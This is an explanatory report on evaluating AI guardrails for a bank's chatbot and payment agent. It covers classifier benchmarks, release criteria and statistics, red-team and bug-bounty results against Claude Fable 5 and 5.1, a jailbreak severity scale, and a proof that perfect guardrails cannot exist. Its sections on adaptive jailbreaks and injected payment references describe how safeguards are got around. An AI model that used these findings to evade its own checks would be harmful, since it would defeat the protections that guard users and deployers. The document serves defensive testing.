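One dataset in *BELLS-O* has 9,069 prompts, all made by disguising 11 requests in different ways. Ten of the requests are harmful, with more than 800 variants each. Their design effect is about 53, so the roughly 8,200 harmful variants give only as much information as about 155 independent prompts. By the formula, a correlation of only 0.06 is enough to produce this design effect. Another dataset has about nine variants of each of 620 harmful requests, and its median design effect is only 1.8. The bank's staff should therefore spend their time writing new requests and make just a few variants of each.

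### A comparison of 33 guardrails

*BELLS-O* is the broadest independent comparison, covering 17 developers. It includes both specialised classifiers and general language models that Waibl and colleagues asked to act as judges. For moderation, which means judging content that nobody has disguised, there are 1,400 prompts in 11 harm categories and 1,300 pairs of prompts and replies. Another 19,049 prompts test jailbreak detection, and 2,228 test the detection of prompt injection. These are some of the results for moderating prompts:

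| Guardrail | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation service (specialised) | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | free |
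| Llama Guard 4 (specialised) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (specialised) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The best guardrails of each type detect about the same share of harmful prompts, and the same is true for replies. The main advantage of specialised classifiers is speed, as they are about five times faster at the median. In an earlier version, Waibl and colleagues also called them about ten times cheaper, but the revised results suggest that cost depends more on how a deployer runs the model. Qwen3Guard-8B's cost fell from 13 cents to 0.4 cents per 1,000 prompts when it processed many prompts at once on a cheaper processor.

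Detection rates differ widely between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. For a bank, the most relevant category is manipulation, which includes scams, fraud and phishing. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 93% of those prompts, OpenAI's moderation service 38%, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety 26% in a single run. Azure detected only 7% of requests about cyberattacks but 90% of hate speech, a pattern that fits the four harms its default filters cover. The bank would do better to choose by the relevant category than by the average, even though the category figures are less precise because each is based on only 100 prompts.

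The results for jailbreaks are very different:

| Guardrail | Disguised harmful prompts detected | Disguised harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 mini (general) | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
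| PIGuard (specialised) | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $0.07 |

The specialised detectors seem to respond to the jailbreak wrapping around a request, while the general models respond more to the request itself. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request as harmless even if it comes in such wrapping. But a bank might be happy to block any message written in code, since customers rarely have a reason to send one. For such a deployer, the 81.9% figure greatly overstates the problem with Lakera Guard. However, Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, which would make it unusable on B at its default settings.

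A general model used as a judge may also run behind its developer's own filters, which can affect its measured accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the disguised harmless prompts, but only 3.5% when cases in which Anthropic's classifiers stopped the model are excluded.

Two specialised detectors did best at catching prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether a text was harmful, and an injected instruction can look harmless. The gap also comes mostly from one of the two datasets. On the other, GPT-5.2 caught 96% and PIGuard 99%. Neither dataset involves an agent, so the bank would have to write its own malicious payment references to test system C.

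*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reported that asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised products of the time. In these results, that still holds for most jailbreaks, but no longer for undisguised content.

### Harder and less familiar test sets

Every prompt in the moderation tests of *BELLS-O* is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. False-positive rates can be far higher on less clear-cut prompts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and took the harmless ones from real conversations. The larger PolyGuard model flagged 9.11% of harmless prompts and missed 9.58% of harmful ones. In *BELLS-O*, the two PolyGuard models flagged just 0.3% of harmless prompts. Part of the gap may come from the labels in *TRACE*, which three language models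 chose by majority vote.

Wu and colleagues also had four models answer the prompts, then tested the guard models on both the replies and the reasoning behind them. The average F1 was 75.8 for prompts, 70.5 for replies and 66.3 for reasoning. A model's reasoning can contain harmful detail even when its reply is a refusal, so a service that displays the reasoning needs to test its guard model on that separately.

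F1 scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks contain different shares of harmful messages. A filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 92 if half the messages are harmful and 70 if 7% are. About 7% are harmful in ToxicChat, one of three public datasets used in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The comparison's headline score is the average F1 across the three datasets. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the models compared.

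Another weakness of public test sets is that developers may have trained their classifiers on them. In Young's test of ten open guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

The drop can't all be attributed to familiarity, because the new prompts were also less openly harmful. One is a message from a supposed vendor asking how to get access to a company's database, which even a careful person might let through. In *BELLS-O*, where all the prompts are openly harmful, Qwen3Guard-8B detected 97.9% of the prompts from public datasets and 91.0% of those the team wrote. That 7-point gap is probably a better guide to the effect of unfamiliar prompts, but every other guardrail also did worse on the team's prompts, so they may just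 be harder.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its model's training data contained test items from S-Eval, a public dataset. Removing the affected category lowered the model's detection rate on S-Eval from 80.6% to 78.4%. The harmful prompts in *TRACE* also come from S-Eval, and several of the people who built S-Eval worked on YuFeng-XGuard, which did best on replies and reasoning in *TRACE*. This doesn't show that YuFeng-XGuard was trained on the test items, but a deployer should give more weight to its results on other data. The bank's own test set avoids this contamination as long as the bank never publishes it or gives it to a vendor.

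### Other languages

A guardrail's accuracy in English is a poor predictor of its accuracy in other languages. Abdullahi and colleagues tested classifiers on conversations in English and ten African languages, with the policy written either in English or in the language of the conversation.

| Classifier | F1, all in English | F1, African language with English policy | F1, all in African language |
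|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Most of the classifiers did much worse outside English. PolyGuard, which is built for many languages, did no worse, but its English score was already low. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did worse with a translated policy, while DynaGuard did better, so a deployer should test both the original and translated policies.

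Guardrails don't always perform best in English, though. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guard models scored higher on Chinese prompts and replies than on English ones. Wu and colleagues sampled the two languages separately, so the Chinese prompts may just have been easier. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests without the help of separate filters. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

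The bank therefore needs enough tests in each language it serves. If it runs 3,000 tests without a failure and 300 of them are in Polish, it can claim a failure rate of at most 0.1% overall, but only of at most 1% for Polish speakers.

### Observe-only trials

Before a guardrail starts blocking, the bank can run it in observe-only mode on live traffic, which adds messages that nobody thought to put in the test set. AI in Testing Daily recommends trying safe chats, borderline questions and longer risky conversations in this mode, and checking the flags on requests and replies separately.

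Such a trial measures false positives well. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages a week, a threshold of 0.5 flags 185 messages, and staff can read them all and find the 100 that are permitted. Misses are much harder to count because they are among the other 9,815 messages. If staff read a random 600 of these, there is about a 39% chance that they find none of the 15 missed requests for advice. In that case, the upper bound on the share of misses among the unflagged messages is 3/600, or 0.5%, which allows for 49 misses. The bank could then say only that the filter catches at least 63% of requests for advice, although the true figure is 85%.

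Reading the messages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. In the example, the 812 messages with scores between 0.2 and 0.5 contain 12 of the 15 misses. Staff should still read a random sample of the lowest scores, where they may find a kind of request that the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

An observe-only trial can't show how people react to a block. Some visitors will rephrase a question until it passes, and others will call the bank. So after the trial, the bank could first turn on blocking for a small share of visitors.

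### Release criteria

The bank should set the pass criteria before it runs the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever result it got. It can derive the criteria from the costs of errors. Suppose it requires system B to miss fewer than 5% of requests for investment advice and to block fewer than 1% of permitted messages. With the earlier figures, a guardrail at both limits would cost the bank 5 × $495 = $2,475 a week in bad advice and 99 × $5 = $495 in wrongly blocked questions.

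The classifier in the earlier example fails at every threshold in its table. At 0.5 it misses 15% of requests for advice, and at 0.2 it blocks 9% of permitted messages. The bank could add a judge as a second stage, improve the classifier, or openly decide to accept a higher error rate. The most serious cases need their own criteria instead of an average. For messages from customers who may be in danger, the criterion could be no failures in 300 different messages. The system should also pass every test for unfiltered routes and outages. Some laws set additional pass criteria.

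A test that allows no errors needs fewer cases but often rejects good guardrails. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.2% of permitted messages has only a 55% chance of passing 300 tests without an error. If the bank instead runs 1,000 tests and allows up to four errors, the filter passes about 95% of the time, and the result supports the same claim of an error rate below 1%.

Repeated attempts weaken either test. A filter with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests by luck, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh messages. Reusing the same messages is worse, because staff will have adjusted the filter to fix the errors they revealed. The bank should keep part of its test set sealed until the final decision.

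### Repeat tests

Test results apply only to the configuration that the bank tested. What it has to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Recalculate the error rates from stored scores, without running the classifier again |
| Policy | Relabel the affected messages, then run the full test set |
| Classifier or its instructions | Run the full test set and choose the threshold again |
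| Guarded model | Generate new replies and tool calls, then test the checks on them, including any probe |
| Software, permissions or provider | Repeat the tests for unfiltered routes and outages |
| No known change | Run a fixed sample on a schedule |

The last row matters because a service can change without notice. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier and found that Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on ordinary prompts had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because its vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful prompts had fallen by 4.3 percentage points for reasons they couldn't identify, even though they had requested the same version by name. Their scoring and software settings had also changed between the runs, which explains most of the other large differences. The bank should keep its test software fixed so that it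 can distinguish changes in the service from changes in its testing.

Comparing two versions by their overall scores can hide new errors. If an update fixes 20 old mistakes and introduces 20 new ones, the score stays the same, but 20 kinds of message that used to work may now fail. It is better to compare the decisions message by message. Let *b* be the number of messages that only the new version gets right and *c* the number that only the old version gets right. McNemar's test then calculates

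(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the versions were equally accurate, a result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Waibl and colleagues used this test to compare guardrails. Of 1,100 harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B alone caught 34 and one of the PolyGuard models alone caught 12, which gives 21²/46 = 9.6, a clear difference. Against gpt-oss-120b the counts were 40 and 23, which gives 4.1. That is above 3.84 but below the stricter limit of about 7.9 that they required because they were comparing ten pairs of guardrails. For the bank, the most useful part of the comparison is the list of messages counted in *c*. Staff should read all of them before the new version goes live, because a single new failure on a report of fraud may matter more than ten corrected questions about fees.

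## Testing against deliberate attack

An accuracy test measures how often a guardrail errs on messages chosen in advance, but an attacker finds out what the guardrail blocks, chooses messages accordingly, and reuses whatever gets through.

Amer and colleagues express the difference as a lower bound on losses. Let α be the share of requests that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets something forbidden past the guardrail, and λ the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per request is then at least α × σ × λ, however low the guardrail's average error is. Suppose system C handles a million requests a month, and ten of them come from fraudsters who each want $4,900. If the fraudsters succeed only 0.1% of the time, as a good result on a test set might suggest, the bank loses an average of $49 a month to them. If they adapt and succeed half the time, it loses an average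 of $24,500, even if the guardrail handles the other 999,990 requests correctly.

Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from failure. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show how results can differ between fixed and adaptive attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests in single messages, both plain and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could develop their own methods, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. The two groups asked different questions, so the results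 aren't strictly comparable, but a deployer who knew only the first result would have been far too confident.

Larger automated tests support the same conclusion. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four types of attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts.

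### Red teams, bounties and automated attackers

A red team attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty invites a wider group to try and pays those who succeed. An automated attacker is a program, usually built around another language model, that keeps trying until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red team | How much skilled work it takes to find a way through | Ideas the team doesn't have or needs more time to develop |
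| Bug bounty | Whether anyone in a large, varied group succeeds | Criminals who would rather keep a method than sell it, and tools the rules exclude |
| Automated attacker | The share of tasks completed on a fixed budget, which allows comparison between versions | Strategies the attacker doesn't know |

The effort an attack takes matters because developers don't expect to stop every attack. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which work across most or all forbidden tasks. The company aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

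A failed attack is evidence for the guardrail only if the model could otherwise have done the task. Anthropic therefore chose cyber tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Testers also need to check apparent successes. In June, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a later version of the Italian study, counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

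### The tests of Fable 5

Fable 5's cyber guardrail is a cascade of a probe and a classifier, and flagged requests usually fall back to the less capable Opus 4.8. Many testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of a longer attack; no reliable way to complete one |
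| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks; none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
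| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five on a published method | One exploit of a flaw in the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |

The UK institute came closest to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute had little more than two days, and its attack was still improving when Anthropic released Fable 5, so its interim results neither confirm nor refute that expectation. The institute also warned that the hours it spent on the attack shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks.

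The bounty figures are weaker evidence than they look. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick variations. Anthropic's launch announcement cites over 1,000 hours of bounty testing as evidence for Fable 5's classifiers, but about 98% of the attempts were on Opus 4.8, although the private bounty did test Fable 5. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 2,000 independent submissions would be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15%, or about one in 670, which a persistent attacker might accept.

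Anthropic also acknowledges that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Its own automated attacker could do both and completed 5% of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't consider this a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual use. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative than the 5% itself, since the attacker and the type of task were the same.

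### The tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that by September 2026 its cyber classifiers had fully saturated the company's fixed test set, meaning they had reached the maximum score. The set could therefore no longer distinguish good classifiers from better ones. Against the automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. These results can't be compared directly with June's 5%, because Anthropic had changed the set of tasks and standardised on eight runs per model. To allow a comparison, it reran the older models under the new conditions.

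Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed these and decided that Fable 5.1 had done only what Anthropic's policy allowed, identifying and patching a flaw in one case and giving other help in the remaining ten. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

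The guardrail never failed by the terms of Anthropic's policy, yet the testers finished with four working exploits. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results alone, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would have tested that expectation.

The other outside testers had less success. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing that could be turned into a weapon. Gray Swan, which also ran the bug bounties, used its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Gray Swan's attacker was also tested in 24 scenarios with known software flaws. Fable 5.1 identified flaws and sometimes demonstrated them, which the policy allows, but did not produce a working exploit.

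The UK institute is missing from this list. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch. The omission matters more because the institute had made the most worrying progress in June.

### The UK institute's principles

A figure such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" isn't enough to justify a release unless somebody has decided how much resistance the system needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore starts with the requirement and works towards a decision in five steps. For system C, they might look like this:

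1. **State the requirement.** A stranger who can write payment references, but can't log in, must not be able to make C send money. This names the attacker and the assumptions as well as the harm.
2. **Plan the safeguards.** The institute distinguishes system safeguards, such as the check on each payment, from access safeguards, such as the customer's login, and maintenance safeguards, such as a procedure for updating the check after a new attack.
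3. **Gather evidence.** The bank combines red-team results, fixed tests and automated attacks, with outsiders either producing the evidence or reviewing it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New attacks can defeat a guardrail that nobody has changed.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The bank writes down why it thinks C meets the requirement and will continue to, then asks outsiders to criticise the argument.

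The principles don't set a pass mark, so a developer could follow them all and still choose an easy requirement. But following them would let a reviewer see that the requirement was easy. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a follow-up from the AI Security Institute, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

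Two successful jailbreaks can differ enormously in the harm they allow. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
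| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

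If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level calculated from the sum, for example if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

How much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have given an attacker a large gain, but the same jailbreak today is rated CJS-0. One of Trajectory Labs' four exploits was for Log4Shell, so it would presumably score zero too.

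Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. If each axis runs from 0 to 4, an expert-level jailbreak that works on almost everything, but is hard to use and has been kept secret by its finder, scores 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A jailbreak that scores 2 on each axis also totals 8. The secret one could become critical very quickly if somebody leaked an easy version, so assessors would have to use their discretion to raise its level.

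Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises another objection, based on experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A score for a jailbreak technique alone leaves out what the targeted system can do. The same jailbreak might make one system write something embarrassing and make another empty an account. Resilient Cyber also doubts that AI companies should own a scale for rating failures of their own products. It prefers an existing project at OWASP, of which its writer is a founding member.

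### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government had no such scale when it acted on the Amazon researchers' bypass, which had made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and demonstrate one exploit. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a configuration of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

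The government responded to the bypass by cutting off a model used around the world. Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, since weaker models could find the same flaws and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale.

The rating has some weaknesses as a defence, though. Anthropic ran the comparison, helped to write the scale and published it after the dispute. Its account doesn't describe how much help the weaker models received, and a model can find a flaw more easily if somebody has already pointed it to the right file. The government also didn't have the comparison on June 12, since Anthropic investigated the report with the government and Amazon over the following two weeks.

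A harmless result can also be a step towards a harmful one. The UK institute's testers had gone from single answers to parts of longer attacks in about two days, so officials could reasonably have worried about what the Amazon method would become. That concern is a reason to find out quickly how far a method extends. If it were enough to justify withdrawing a model, it would justify withdrawing almost any model, because testers find minor jailbreaks in all of them.

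Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this is again a result on a known attack, and variations might succeed more often. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let anyone search source code for flaws, so getting at least part of what the Amazon researchers obtained probably no longer requires a jailbreak.

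A bank that had built system B on Fable 5 would have lost its chatbot for 19 days because of a bypass unrelated to banking. To keep the chatbot running, the bank would have needed a second model and a guardrail already tested with that model.

### Can any guardrail be perfect?

Anthropic's belief that some jailbreaks will always remain rests on experience. The theorem that Amer and colleagues published in November 2026, which came up earlier with the payment limit, sets a related limit by proof. It has four premises:

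1. The guardrail is a program that always finishes and returns either "block" or "pass". It can itself be a language model.
2. The policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts, so whether a text is forbidden doesn't depend on who asks for it or reads it.
3. The model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices.
4. A perfect guardrail blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

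A perfect guardrail therefore exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guardrail. Conversely, suppose a perfect guardrail exists and take any text. A program can try every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces that text, and this search ends by premise 3. The program then submits the prompt and the text to the guardrail, whose verdict is correct by assumption. Together, the search and the guardrail are an algorithm that decides the policy.

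For some policies, no algorithm can be a perfect guardrail. Suppose the bank forbids any program that would delete customer records when run. Take an arbitrary program P, and write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes the records. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. A perfect guardrail could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

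If a policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can apply it correctly to every text, then every guardrail for it makes infinitely many errors. If a guardrail made only finitely many, an engineer could list the corrections in a table, and the guardrail and table together would apply the policy perfectly, which is impossible. A guardrail that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

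Amer and colleagues accept that real models have a maximum output length, which contradicts premise 3. With a length limit, there are only finitely many forbidden texts, so a perfect guardrail exists, if only as an enormous list. But nobody could write that list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guardrail for every length limit. The theorem doesn't rule out a shorter method for a particular system. However, Amer and colleagues cite Ball and colleagues, who show under cryptographic assumptions that an efficient filter need not exist even where a perfect one does.

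Another reply is that many useful policies are decidable. A program can check exactly for banned phrases. It can also check whether code deletes a record within its first million steps by running that many steps in isolation. System C's daily payment limit is also decidable. But the ability to stop every action doesn't help when the monitor must judge a text's meaning to decide whether to block it. Before C sends a customer a letter, for example, the monitor has to decide whether the letter is misleading, which is the original problem.

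The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate. In any fixed pattern of use, a finite list of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of the outputs. A guardrail that passes only the permitted texts on that list never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Similarly, virus scanners are useful even though Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus.

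Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber's explanation is that finite rules can't cover the infinite ways of phrasing a request, but this is incomplete, because a single rule that blocks everything would cover them all. Such a limit matters only for a guardrail that must also let useful requests through.

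For policies that no guardrail can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate, a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Instead of requiring that system B never give investment advice, the bank could require a miss rate below 5% on ordinary traffic and no repeatable bypass after five days of work by two experienced testers. The bank can still require that system C never exceed its $5,000 limit, as long as every payment goes through the server that enforces it.

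## What a risk tier is

An error rate that the bank can tolerate in system B's chat replies would be far too high for system C's payments. Governments and AI companies often sort systems into a few classes, called risk tiers, and fix the safeguards for each class in advance instead of working out limits, tests and checks from scratch for every new system.

A risk tier consists of a test for who or what belongs to it and the safeguards that follow. For example, OMB, the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant impacts when deployed. If the bank calls system C "high-risk" but runs it exactly as before, the label is not a tier because no safeguards come with it.

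### Four bases for a tier

A system's risk tier can depend on how the system is used, what the model can do, who the user is, or what actions the system may take without approval.

**Use.** Canada's federal government uses its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to rate software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The tool is a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data can add 55 points and questions about the impact on people 52, while the type of decision can add only 8. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The safeguards below come from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

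| Level | Score | Typical impact | Final decision | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | Software may make it | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person must make it | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must make it | At least two experts |

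Another 41 questions cover measures that reduce the risk, such as consultation and data quality checks. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for these, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. Suppose a project scores 90 out of 169, or 53%. This puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II, where software may make the final decision alone.

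A risk tier can depend on a model's capability, because the same request can lead to more harm with a more capable model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a fallback for cybersecurity and biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can do less damage with them. Developers often define such tiers with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards.

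A risk tier can apply to the user. In June 2026, OpenAI had three levels of access for cybersecurity work. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for tasks such as code review. Verified defenders got "more precise safeguards" for work such as malware analysis. A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised break-in testing, with stronger identity checks and account controls. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. In such schemes, users at higher levels face fewer content restrictions but more identity checks. The June rules barred customers from using the higher levels of access in products for the public, so the bank's security team could apply for that access but could not use it in system B.

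The American high-impact category depends partly on how much a system does by itself. An AI use counts as high-impact only if the AI is the "principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Canada instead assigns the impact level first, and that level determines whether software may decide alone. For an agent like system C, the bank can set limits on specific actions. It might let C look up a balance alone but require approval before C pays someone new.

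### Severity levels and product tiers

A severity level describes a piece of content or an incident, while a risk tier describes a system, model or user. Microsoft's four grades of self-harm content and the CJS scale for jailbreaks are severity levels. A violent threat is just as severe if it reaches system A, which is low-risk. Even in a week when every message is harmless, system C can still empty an account. A tier can determine which severity levels a filter blocks.

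A product tier describes the quality of a service, not the risk of its use. Amazon Bedrock sells guardrails in a "classic" and a "standard" tier. The AWS post that HKU SPACE copied recommends standard for most uses because it is more accurate, covers more languages and has higher quotas. But a quiz game can run on standard and a payment agent on classic. A risk tier is also different from a price plan. OpenAI, for example, warned that a purchase alone would not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

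### The argument for tiers

The case for matching guardrails to risk has four premises:

1. Some systems can do much more harm than others.
2. Guardrails have costs, and stricter ones usually cost more.
3. People can assign systems to tiers reliably enough.
4. Stricter guardrails reduce the harm that put a system in a high tier.

Suppose all four are true, and A and B each produce 1,000 replies that have a 5% chance of being bad. A wrongly blocked reply costs $5 on either system. A bad draft from A costs $20 of an employee's time, and bad advice from B costs $495. Blocking all the replies on one system costs 950 × $5 = $4,750. Letting them through costs 50 × $20 = $1,000 on A and 50 × $495 = $24,750 on B. The bank therefore loses least by letting A's replies through and blocking B's. Using one rule for both systems would cost $3,750 more if it blocked every reply and $20,000 more if it let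 every reply through.

#### Do harms differ between systems?

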